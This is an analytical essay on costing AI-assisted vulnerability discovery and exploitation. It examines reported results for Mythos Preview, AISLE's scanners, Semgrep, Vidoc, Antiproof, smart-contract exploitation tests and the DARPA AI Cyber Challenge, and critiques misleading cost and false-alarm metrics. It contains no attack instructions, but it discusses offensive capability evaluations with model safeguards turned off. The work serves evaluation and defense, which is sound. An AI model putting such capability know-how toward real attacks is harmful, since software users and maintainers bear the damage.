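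Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra discusses cost only in words. It compares the cost of Astra's successful runs with that of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it assumes equal token prices, so the comparison reflects only token use. A ratio of the two models' token use would have been much more useful, because readers could have multiplied it by the ratio of their actual prices. For example, if Astra used half as many tokens but cost three times as much per token, its successful runs would be 50% more expensive.

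It would also help to know which successful runs Irregular compared. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. If the averages cover everything each model solved, Astra's include at least 52 challenges that Sol didn't solve, which were presumably harder and more expensive. The comparison would then understate Astra's advantage on the challenges that both models solved.

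Confidentiality doesn't seem to be a good reason to leave out the total cost and the number of successes, since neither reveals how an attack works. Developers might have better reasons to withhold an unreleased model's token counts, which could hint at how it was built, or its unannounced prices, but those reasons don't apply for long after launch.

### A reporting entry for Zero Energy

For a task that someone could repeat, the headline figure should normally be the expected cost per success, reported with the number of successes and the limit on each run. The median is a good second figure. An evaluator who publishes the cost of the cheapest run should put it lower down and say how many runs there were, e.g. "about $50, the lowest of 12". Reporters may still lead with the $50, but they would have to cut the words that qualify it.

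The Zero Energy entry below is based on the accounts by Constantin and Thesis9. "To check" marks a gap that readers would need to fill from AISI's technical report. The minimums come from the calculations above.

| Conditions | All three models |
|---|---|
| Task | Compromise a simulated company network with no planted way in |
| Starting point | More internal access than intended, no login credentials, no internet |
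| Defenses | Automated controls, no active security team |
| Cyber safeguards | Off |
| Human help during runs | None |
| Scaffold and version | To check |
| Limits on tokens, dollars and time | To check |
| Price sheet and its date | To check |
| Costs left out | To check |

| Results | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 12 | 12 | To check |
| Runs completed | 12 | 11 | To check |
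| Successes | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Expected cost per success | To check (at least $119) | To check (at least $234) | No successes |
| Median successful run | $168 | $429 | No successes |
| Cheapest successful run | About $50, the lowest of 12 | To check | No successes |
| Total spending | To check (at least $1,430) | To check (at least $2,570) | To check |
| Tokens of each billed kind | To check | To check | To check |

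The price sheet needs a date. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the results about two weeks after, so the dollar amounts could be based on the launch prices or on prices assumed earlier.

The most important gaps are in the last column. If Sol had failed ten times at $50 per run, its cost per success would probably be above $193. That is barely more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median, so the test would be weak evidence that Sol was far behind. If each failure had cost $1,000, the probable minimum would be about $3,900, and the difference between the two models would be hard to dispute.

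## Judging a claim that a cheaper model reproduced a result

On the day Anthropic published its search of OpenBSD, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Other companies soon ran their own tests and reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

### Full and partial replication

A full replication reaches the same outcome as the original on the same target, from the same starting information and with no extra hints or human help. Someone also has to check the outcome as carefully as the original was checked. To show that the replication was cheaper, its reported cost has to include every run, even the failed ones.

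A partial replication reproduces one step of the original, or reaches its outcome with help the original did not have.

Most of the later tests tried to reproduce one or both of two Mythos Preview results. Carlini and colleagues describe the original conditions:

| Condition | FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | Source code, a running copy and a short request to find a flaw | The same |
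| Human help after the request | None | None |
| Outcome | A working exploit that takes full control of a server | A flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine |
| Cost | Not published | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs |

Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files in FreeBSD, another operating system, for several hours before it produced an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw to carry out an attack. The cost of that search is unpublished, so nobody can show that they reproduced it for less.

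Nobody can fully recreate the original conditions. Carlini and colleagues searched for unknown flaws partly because a model can't have memorized them. Once a flaw is public, a newer model may have been trained on descriptions of it, and anyone who builds a scaffold to find it knows what kind of mistake to look for. The closest available test uses a model whose training ended before the flaw became public, in a scaffold that nobody tuned on that flaw.

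### How partial claims differ

A model that starts with the whole codebase has to decide where to look. One that starts with the right file may have only a thousand or so lines to search, and one that starts with the vulnerable function only has to recognize what is wrong.

What the model achieved matters as much as the help it received. If a model only describes a flaw, the description may be wrong. It can prove the flaw exists by, for example, making the program crash. Building a working exploit is usually much harder. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that public debate calls all three "bugs" and treats them as equally valuable.

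A model can match the original outcome without doing all of the original work. In *MAD Bugs*, the security company Calif describes asking Claude to write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw three days after FreeBSD published an advisory about it. Claude produced a working exploit after about four hours of work, but it didn't have to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues, apparently referring to the same work, say that an outside company got Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but that Opus needed human guidance.

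### AISLE's eight models

AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, published the company's test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on April 7, 2026. He gave eight small or cheap models the functions that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. Each model got a single call and had no tools, so it could not run anything.

The FreeBSD prompt also explained what the function did and which value came from the network. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model that Fort priced at $0.11 per million tokens.

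Fort graded the models' answers on the subtler OpenBSD flaw from A+ to F. Two days later, Fort also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function, after a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in it.

| Model | Found FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD grade | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | A− | 3 of 3 |
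| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | B+ | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | B− | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | C+ | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | C | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | D | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | F | 1 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b, which was graded A+, gave a full account of the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen3 32B described the code as "robust". The prompt had told the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is an essential part of the flaw. A model searching a whole operating system would not be given that hint about this particular code.

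The false alarms are the more serious problem. The six models with three runs on each function reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable one and in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. They were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there as when it wasn't. GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in all six of its runs. It described the real flaw correctly, so it wasn't just guessing, but no one could tell from its verdict alone whether the code was safe.

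Repaired code is a hard test for false alarms because it looks almost exactly like vulnerable code. Ordinary functions would presumably cause fewer false alarms. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either the vulnerable or the repaired version, but with only three correct answers, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%.

Fort also told seven of the models which of FreeBSD's usual defenses were missing and asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw. They gave plausible plans, but none solved the main difficulty the way Mythos Preview had, though several suggested alternatives. Nobody ran the plans, so this tested only how the models reason about exploits and doesn't show whether they could build one.

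Fort acknowledged these limits, writing that the experiments "do not demonstrate that open models can autonomously discover and weaponize this vulnerability" from start to finish. The post also calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. That bound may be too low, because a model with tools could test its findings and discard some of the false ones.

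### What $0.11 per million tokens leaves out

The $0.11 is GPT-OSS-20b's price per million output tokens, not the cost of the call. AISLE's later price list gives that figure, along with $0.03 per million input tokens. If the FreeBSD prompt was 2,000 tokens long and the answer 1,000, the call cost less than $0.0002.

Searching for the flaw would take far more tokens. AISLE counts about 7.5 million lines in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. At 12 tokens a line and the same prices, reading it once would cost about $2.70, roughly 16,000 times as much as the single call. That is still very cheap, but it doesn't include the cost of writing answers, rereading code or checking what the model reports.

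*System Over Model*, Fort's follow-up post of April 14, made a more misleading comparison. It compared a model that costs $0.20 per million input tokens with Anthropic's "price tag in the tens of thousands of dollars" and put the difference in cost at over 100 times. This compares a token price with the price of a whole search, and that search was of OpenBSD, while the flaw in question was in FreeBSD.

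The factor of 100 seems to come from token prices. Fort assumed that Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, which is 125 times the cheaper model's $0.20. The price ratio equals the ratio of total costs only if both models use the same number of input and output tokens. A cheap model that needed ten times as many tokens would be about 12 times cheaper, and there would be no saving if it never found the flaw.

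Fort's post contains a better figure for comparison. AISLE spent under $100 on model calls for scans of the whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels plus all its smaller tests. Anthropic's total for OpenBSD was up to 200 times that. Both figures are totals for searches, but Fort doesn't report that AISLE's scan found the OpenBSD flaw, so the reported results differ.

### Giving the models a whole file

Three companies tested what happens when a model gets the file that contains the flaw and has to find the right function itself.

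Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) used a simple prompt that asked for the vulnerability in the file. The company, which sells code-scanning software, tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, running each model eight times on each of two flaws. One of the 40 answers on the OpenBSD file and two of the 40 on the FreeBSD file named the right function as the main finding. None of the 80 answers was completely correct.

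The models did much better when Semgrep gave them just the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognized the FreeBSD flaw, at least in general terms, in all 24 of their runs, and Qwen did in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Only four of 40 answers included all three parts of the explanation, and one of those concluded that the code was safe.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, summarizes this by saying the models still mostly failed when they had the function. That summary is reasonable for OpenBSD if only a complete explanation counts, but Semgrep's tables contradict it for FreeBSD.

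Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) used a more elaborate method. The model, rather than anyone at Vidoc, divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each one. The agents could look at the rest of the code to confirm or reject a suspicion. For the FreeBSD file, the model's plan had 42 chunks, one of which was the vulnerable function.

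AISLE's follow-up used a scanner called nano-analyzer. One model call writes a short security briefing about a file, another looks for flaws, and several more review each finding. The scanner can search the code for a word or phrase but can't run anything. AISLE gave it the 1,653-line FreeBSD file without pointing to the function.

The same models got very different results from the same files:

| Flaw | Model | Semgrep, simple prompt | Vidoc, file in chunks | AISLE scanner |
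|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| FreeBSD | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | Not reported |
| OpenBSD | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | Not reported |

Some of the difference comes from scoring. The Semgrep column counts only the main finding in each answer. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming something else. The other two companies counted the flaw if it appeared anywhere among the findings.

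Scoring can't explain the OpenBSD results for Opus 4.6, though. The model never mentioned the right function in Semgrep's eight runs, but it found the flaw in every one of Vidoc's. This is probably because Vidoc split the file into chunks, which let the model examine each function as closely as if someone had picked it out. The result is good evidence for AISLE's view that a scaffold can do some of the work of isolating the relevant code.

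AISLE's scanner also did well with smaller models. Across six models with three runs each, it found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none here. However, AISLE only counted false alarms about this flaw, so a run could have reported several nonexistent flaws elsewhere in the file and still scored as correct.

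Neither company had the same success with every flaw it tried. Vidoc Security also tested its two models on flaws in three other programs. Both found the one in the encryption library Botan in all three runs but only partly identified those in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. AISLE tried its scanner on 15 flaws that the company had earlier found in OpenSSL, another encryption library, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort published detailed results for one of them, chosen because the scanner detected it most reliably.

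A larger AISLE study, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what cheap models can do with the right files. It tested ten small or cheap models on 95 published flaws that AISLE's system had originally found. For each flaw, every model scanned the one to seven relevant files four times. The best model found 65 of the 95.

The median model found only 31% of the 45 flaws in programs written in C, the language of both operating-system kernels, and the best model found 62%. The FreeBSD flaw therefore seems easier to find than most flaws of its kind, so eight successes out of eight on it are weak evidence that models can find the others.

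The best model's four scans cost $128, or just under $2 per flaw found. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find the right files in a whole codebase, so the $2 excludes the cost of finding those files.

Vidoc's cost figure is not evidence that its method was cheaper than Anthropic's. Vidoc spent up to $30 to scan a file. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD averaged under $20 each, and each run focused on one file. Vidoc's main argument, that the capability was already publicly available, doesn't depend on price. But at $30 a file, scanning 300 files would cost $9,000 before anyone checks the findings.

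### Searching a whole codebase

AISLE also ran nano-analyzer on the entire FreeBSD kernel, with no hints about where to look. The default model was GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest in its family. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants.

Several of the flaws were real, including two in the same part of the kernel as the one Mythos Preview had found. A FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one of those two by the time of the post. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, which the FreeBSD security team was still investigating. This is much stronger evidence for cheap models than the April 7 test, because nobody knew about these flaws in advance.

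It still isn't a replication of the Mythos Preview result, because AISLE had tested the known flaw separately, on a single file. Fort argues that this makes no difference, because the scanner handles every file independently and would produce the same finding in a scan of the whole kernel.

That is true of the finding but not of the next step, choosing which findings to review. Suppose 400 findings survived and AISLE reviewed the 40 with the highest confidence scores. If those scores were no better than chance, a real flaw would have a 10% probability of reaching a reviewer. The scores are probably better than that, but Fort doesn't say where the known flaw would have ranked.

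An independent test on the security blog clearbluejar showed this problem. It used AISLE's scanner with open-weight models on local hardware. The first scan seemed to miss the flaw, but a repeat scan reported it among 30 false alarms. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the false alarms to five and kept the real flaw. The tester already knew which finding was real, so the stage might not work as well in a new search.

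The strongest replication claim comes from *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. In its method, language models write detectors for common types of flaw, and the detectors then search a codebase without further model calls. A model tries to prove that each suspected flaw is real by attacking a test copy of the program, and an automatic check determines whether the attack worked.

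On OpenBSD, the detectors flagged 4,118 places in the code. The system produced 190 proofs that a flaw existed and 65 that an attacker could exploit one, for a total of $612. Shakevsky and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's $20,000 and call their system 33 times cheaper. They also report reproducing the two flaws Mythos Preview had found, for $0.46 in OpenBSD and $1.73 in FreeBSD.

The $612 can fairly be compared with the $20,000 because both cover a search of the same operating system, and neither relies on someone pointing to the right code. The factor of 33 is still open to doubt. The $612 pays for running the detectors and checking the results, but not for developing the detectors. Antiproof builds them from published flaws, and the OpenBSD flaw was public by July 2026. People also reviewed the test environments, which would cost extra.

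The $0.46 figure is much less useful because, like Anthropic's $50 for the successful run, it leaves out the cost of examining everything else. The system checked all 4,118 places at an average cost of about 15 cents each, so $0.46 is what one slightly expensive check cost.

A cheap model can also have the lowest cost per flaw and miss most of what a stronger model finds. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models search the same 12 parts of the Windows kernel for any flaws. DeepSeek had the lowest cost, at $11 per distinct flaw. But the three open-weight models, including DeepSeek, each found between 13 and 19 flaws, while the best model found 116. Early in its searches, the best model had already found 51 flaws for about $1,500, or $29 each.

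DeepSeek was the better buy for someone who wants a few flaws in Windows and doesn't care which, but its $11 cost is irrelevant to someone who wants the flaws that only the best model found.

### Was isolating the code the hard part?

AISLE responds that the system around the model is responsible for isolating code. Anthropic's scaffold also narrowed the search, by ranking the files. AISLE argues that a cheap model can skip the ranking and read everything. More generally, it concludes that the security expertise built into a system matters more than the choice of model.

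Critics reply that recognizing a flaw is the easy part once you have the right function. Semgrep compares the situation to what happened after Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL, was announced and many companies rushed to show that their tools could find it too. Semgrep also claims that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked, which seems exaggerated because the OpenBSD prompt contained a strong hint but no explanation.

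Both sides are partly right because "isolating" can refer to two tasks. One is giving every function to a model, which Vidoc's chunking and AISLE's scanner do automatically. This task looks solved, and it costs very little with a cheap model.

The other job is deciding which reports to believe. If a kernel has 100,000 functions and a model raises a false alarm on 2% of them, it produces 2,000 false reports alongside the few real ones. Researchers who hand a model the vulnerable function remove this problem, because they already know the right answer is "yes". AISLE's April 7 test therefore left out the cost of separating real flaws from false alarms.

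AISLE has since offered evidence from new discoveries. In a later post, it reported finding six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none. Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's system matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws, though not at writing exploits.

These results support the claim that AISLE has a good system. They are weaker evidence that cheap models are enough, because the company uses many models, which have included Anthropic's. In a forum comment, Fort argues that Mythos Preview is not significantly better than much cheaper models at finding unknown flaws. Testing that claim would require AISLE to publish which models made the discoveries and what the whole search cost.

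All the companies in this dispute have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to its models and would benefit from having a restricted model with unique abilities. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws, so the idea that the system matters more than the model is good for its business. Vidoc and Semgrep also sell security products, and each company's post recommends the kind of tool it makes. These interests don't make the results wrong. AISLE published its prompts and the models' full answers, which let critics spot the hint about sequence numbers.

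### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Even a perfect replication of the search for flaws would leave much of what Anthropic claimed untested. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Anthropic had worried most about Mythos Preview turning flaws into complete attacks. In an earlier Anthropic experiment with flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

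Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. For exploits, the research group combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was much less certain about finding flaws. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was offering selected organizations up to $100 million in free usage at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It concluded that the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging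 which flaws were serious.

That conclusion seems right given the evidence in June, but Epoch AI cites AISLE's test as a sign that older models were already good at finding flaws, and the models in that test didn't have to find any. The Vidoc results would have been better evidence. The later Windows benchmark is closer still to the evidence Epoch AI lacked, because it measures both the number of flaws found and the cost of finding them, but it doesn't establish how Mythos Preview would have compared.

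### Rewriting a headline

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported on the AISLE and Vidoc tests. Its full headline adds that "small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs Anthropic showcased", but the article is more careful and describes the false alarms and the mixed results on OpenBSD.

"Hunt" is the wrong word for models that were given the vulnerable function. Vidoc's models had to search a file, but they were GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open. The phrase "the same bugs" suggests a general result, but AISLE tested two flaws, and only one model fully explained the harder one.

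An accurate headline would be "Small AI models recognize a flaw Mythos found, when shown the code that contains it", because it includes the help the models had. A subheading could add that each call probably cost less than a cent, not counting the work of finding the code.

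## Pricing the steps that a partial result leaves out

A partial result can still help to estimate the cost of a whole task, as long as someone prices the missing steps. Finding a flaw in software usually takes five: searching for code worth examining, detecting the flaw in it, checking the reports, proving that the flaw is real, and repairing or exploiting it. The estimate is

total cost = sum over all steps of (price of doing the step once × number of times)

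The number of times a step runs often affects the total cost more than the price of each run. Detection has to run on every piece of code that the search turns up, while a repair happens once per real flaw.

### An invented search

Suppose that one of a program's 20,000 functions is flawed and that a cheap model always flags it. The model reads every function, using 2,000 tokens on each. The scan takes 40 million tokens, which cost $4.40 at $0.11 per million.

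The model will also flag some functions that have nothing wrong with them. If it does this half the time, someone has to check about 10,000 reports.

| | 50% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| Reports to check | about 10,000 | about 200 |
| Checking by a stronger model, $1 each | $10,000 | $200 |
| Checking by a person, $40 each | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The later steps add little to the total because there is only one real flaw. An engineer at $100 an hour who spent an eight-hour day proving and repairing it would add $800.

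The token price hardly matters here either. A model that cost 100 times as much per token would scan the program for $440. If it had the 1% false-alarm rate and the cheap model had the 50% rate, the expensive model would be far cheaper overall, at $640 instead of about $10,000 with the $1 checks. It would justify its price by cutting the false-alarm rate by just 2.2 percentage points, or by 0.05 points if people did the checking. (Token prices start to matter again once false alarms are rare and checks are cheap. In the $640 total, the scan costs more than the checking.)

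One remedy is to scan everything three times and keep only the functions that the model flags every time. If its mistakes were independent, this would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 2,500 for another $8.80. But three of AISLE's models made the same mistake on the repaired code in all three runs, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

### How good the checks are

The $1 and $40 prices are roughly those reported for a similar job in *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026). *VEX-BENCH* contains 75 cases in which a program uses a library with a known flaw, and the task is to determine whether the flaw affects the program. People with security experience took about 30 minutes per case, which comes to $40 at an assumed $80 an hour. The nine models cost between $0.03 and $1.08 per case.

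On average, GPT-5.5 as a checker recognized 16 of the 22 real problems and wrongly accepted about 2 of the 53 false ones, at $1.08 a case. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized about 19 of the real problems and wrongly accepted 6 of the false ones, at $0.60 a case.

With the same error rates, GPT-5.5 would reduce the 10,000 false alarms in the invented search to about 385. A person could check those for $15,400, which brings the total to about $26,000 instead of $400,000. Opus 4.6 would be less expensive to run but would leave about 1,130 false alarms, for a total of about $51,000. However, GPT-5.5 would have a 27% chance of throwing out the one real flaw, compared with 12% for Opus, and losing that flaw would make the whole search worthless.

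These error rates might not apply to reports about a program's own code, especially if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the scanner. About 12% of the study's human labels also needed further discussion or a correction when a second person reviewed them, so a reliable human check probably costs more than $40.

### Cost per finding

Some evaluators divide the cost of a scan by the number of findings, which makes a tool look cheaper the more false alarms it raises. In the invented search, the model with 50% false alarms costs 0.04 cents per finding and the model with 1% costs 2.2 cents, so the noisy model looks about 50 times cheaper. Adding the $1 checks to the cost of the scan and dividing by the number of real flaws, which is one here, gives about $10,000 for the noisy model and $204 for the other.

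pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026), from the maker of an automated hacking tool, makes the same argument and recommends dividing by captured flags instead, since a model can't get a flag by imagining a flaw. The tool solved 93 of 95 challenges for $483.75, or $5.20 per flag. That seems like a fair figure for the challenges. But the post also uses it to estimate that ten verified findings in a real codebase would cost about $52, and real flaws don't come with flags. It warns elsewhere that a real codebase could take 5 to 20 times as many tokens, which would raise the price to between $26 and $104 per finding before anyone had checked it.

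The denominator of a cost-per-finding figure should include only verified findings, and the tool that made a finding shouldn't be the one to verify it. In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, received a report from a Mythos Preview scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) points out that the AI itself had confirmed them. The curl team accepted one as a vulnerability. According to SecurityWeek, three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

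A larger batch arrived in November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

If the scan had cost $1,000, that would be $22 for each of the 45 reports, $24 per real problem or $200 per vulnerability. The cost per vulnerability depends on the project's rules. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so the same reports might have given a lower figure a year earlier.

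A count also doesn't measure how serious the flaws are. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find a flaw in curl that was probably worth more than all 45 of the later findings. It was one of curl's worst in years and could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

### Searching 2,849 smart contracts

Published searches that cover most of the steps are a good test of this reasoning. One of the clearest is a December 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research program run with Anthropic. It tested models on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money, so a flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly.

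The study began with a partial task in which ten models tried to exploit 405 contracts that real attackers had already stolen from. With eight attempts each, the models together succeeded on 207. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this result can't show whether such attacks would be profitable, because someone had already picked out the vulnerable contracts.

GPT-5 then examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, once each. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 on average, and found two vulnerable contracts. That is $1,738 per vulnerable contract, roughly 700 times the $2.44 one might have predicted from the model's success rate of about half on the robbed contracts, at $1.22 per run. The two successful runs were a tiny part of the total cost, just as the $50 run was a tiny part of the cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search.

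The $3,476 covers detection, proof, the exploit and checking. Checking cost almost nothing because a program ran each attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain and tested whether the attacker's balance had gone up. A false alarm in this test cost $1.22 and took up no one's time.

The total excludes most of the search step. Over 9.4 million contracts had appeared on the blockchain in the previous six months, and running GPT-5 on all of them would have cost about $11.5 million. The researchers used public data to narrow these to contracts for tradeable tokens that had published source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available to trade. These filters were cheap, but few other targets have a public record of how much money they hold.

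Xiao and colleagues call their cost a rough upper bound because an attacker could filter more cleverly. That may be true of this search, but two successes are too few to infer much about the next search. The 95% range for the cost per vulnerable contract is about $480 to $14,400. The average exploit was worth $1,847, only $109 more than it cost to find, so a slightly less lucky search would have lost money.

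### What DARPA's $152 paid for

In August 2025, DARPA, a US military research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, seven teams' automated systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in open-source software and trying to repair them. Of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, the systems found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and repaired 11 of those.

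DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". ACTION, a research institute connected with one of the teams, instead describes this figure as the average cost to identify and patch a vulnerability.

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the competition's manager, Andrew Carney, defined the $152 figure as the cost per successful task. Systems could submit four kinds of task: an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a bug report from another tool, or a "bundle" linking results about the same flaw. A system that found a flaw, patched it and bundled the two results had three successes, which would cost $456 even by DARPA's count.

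The number of successes behind the $152 figure looks high. The teams spent $359,000, so $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. The results in *SoK*, a later study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), add up to only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates. Duplicates probably explain most of the difference, since one system, before it crashed, produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw.

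| What the $359,000 is divided by | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | $835 |
| Different flaws found | 72 | $4,990 |
| Different flaws repaired | 54 | $6,650 |

The figures in the last two rows are higher than a buyer would pay, because seven teams paid to search the same code and a buyer would run only one system. The three prize winners each spent between about $1,600 and $3,300 per correct patch.

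The $359,000 covers computing and language models during the final, including failed attempts. Models accounted for $82,000 of it, so a figure based on tokens alone would have missed over three-quarters of the cost. The $359,000 total leaves out two years of development, the organizers' work in judging the results, and the work of getting the repairs into real software. DARPA later offered the finalists another $1.4 million, up to $10,000 per project, for finding and fixing flaws in important packages. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also tracked how the teams dealt with the maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities.

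### Paying people to check

Zhang, Park and colleagues also compared automatic tests with human review of repairs. They gave two coding agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. In 110 cases, an agent's patch passed every automatic test, but human reviewers rejected 46 of these patches. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others introduced new bugs.

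The agents cost $341 to run. The reviews took two person-weeks, or about $8,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Each correct patch cost about $5 counting only the agents and about $130 including the reviews.

Token spending is also the only published cost of a trial described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Over a month, staff from nine government organizations used AI to scan their public code. They spent £13,000 on tokens and reported 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. The organizations already knew about some of these weaknesses and had dealt with them, so the cost per new flaw was higher.

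Nobody priced the staff time, although the work took place at weekly in-person events and one team had a person check every line of the results that the agents had passed on. If three people from each organization had attended four full-day events at £50 an hour, their time would have cost about £40,000, three times as much as the tokens. That figure is a guess, but the government also concluded that the difficulty lies in checking, because agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them.

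Open-source maintainers have the same problem and usually aren't paid to deal with it. In 2025, most of their complaints were about invented flaws. Open Source Security's *curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025) describes a report that included debugging output for functions that didn't exist, and estimates that a single AI report could take hours to investigate.

By late 2026, Stenberg wrote that such reports had practically disappeared and that the large number of good reports was a harder problem. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes an earlier post in which Stenberg said that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. In October it moved the less serious ones to a public list, partly so that more people could help.

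The invented search above therefore understates the cost of handling true reports, because it treats them as almost free. Of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, 41 described real problems, and someone had to understand each of those and write or review a fix. Eleven were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about them. With the $40 check, assessing all 45 would cost $1,800, or $360 per vulnerability. At three hours each and $80 an hour, it would cost $10,800, or $2,160 per vulnerability. Neither total includes the cost of the fixes.

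An hourly rate also assumes that someone is available to hire. According to LWN, Stenberg told a conference in early 2026 that the median open-source project has one maintainer. At ten reports a week, that person would need about 19 years to check the 10,000 false alarms, regardless of budget.

### When a machine can do the checking

Cheap models are much easier to justify when a machine can check their work. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while an expensive one costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Every attempt, right or wrong, produces a report that a person or a machine has to check.

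| Price of each check | Cheap model, cost per success | Expensive model, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (automatic) | $5.50 | $12.51 |
| $40 (a person) | $2,005 | $62.50 |

The cheap model's 49 failures for each success hardly matter if the checks are automatic, but if people do the checking, those failures make it over 30 times as expensive as the other model. Fort argues that many passable models reading all of the code will find more flaws than one excellent model that has to choose which parts to read. That is plausible if the cheap models can prove their own findings, but much less so if one person has to check them all.

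The best-known automatic check is whether a program crashes, which systems in the DARPA final could test by running the program on an input. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mostly on fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, and used language models only in supporting roles. It spent about $1,100 on models and submitted about 41 correct proofs of flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $29,400 on models and submitted 43.

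42-b3yond-6ug spent $27 per proof on model use, compared with Team Atlanta's $684. The $27 figure is misleading on its own because 42-b3yond-6ug also spent $38,700 on computing, which brings its total to about $970 per proof. Team Atlanta's total was about $2,400 per proof, but it also repaired far more flaws, partly because a bug stopped 42-b3yond-6ug from submitting many of its patches.

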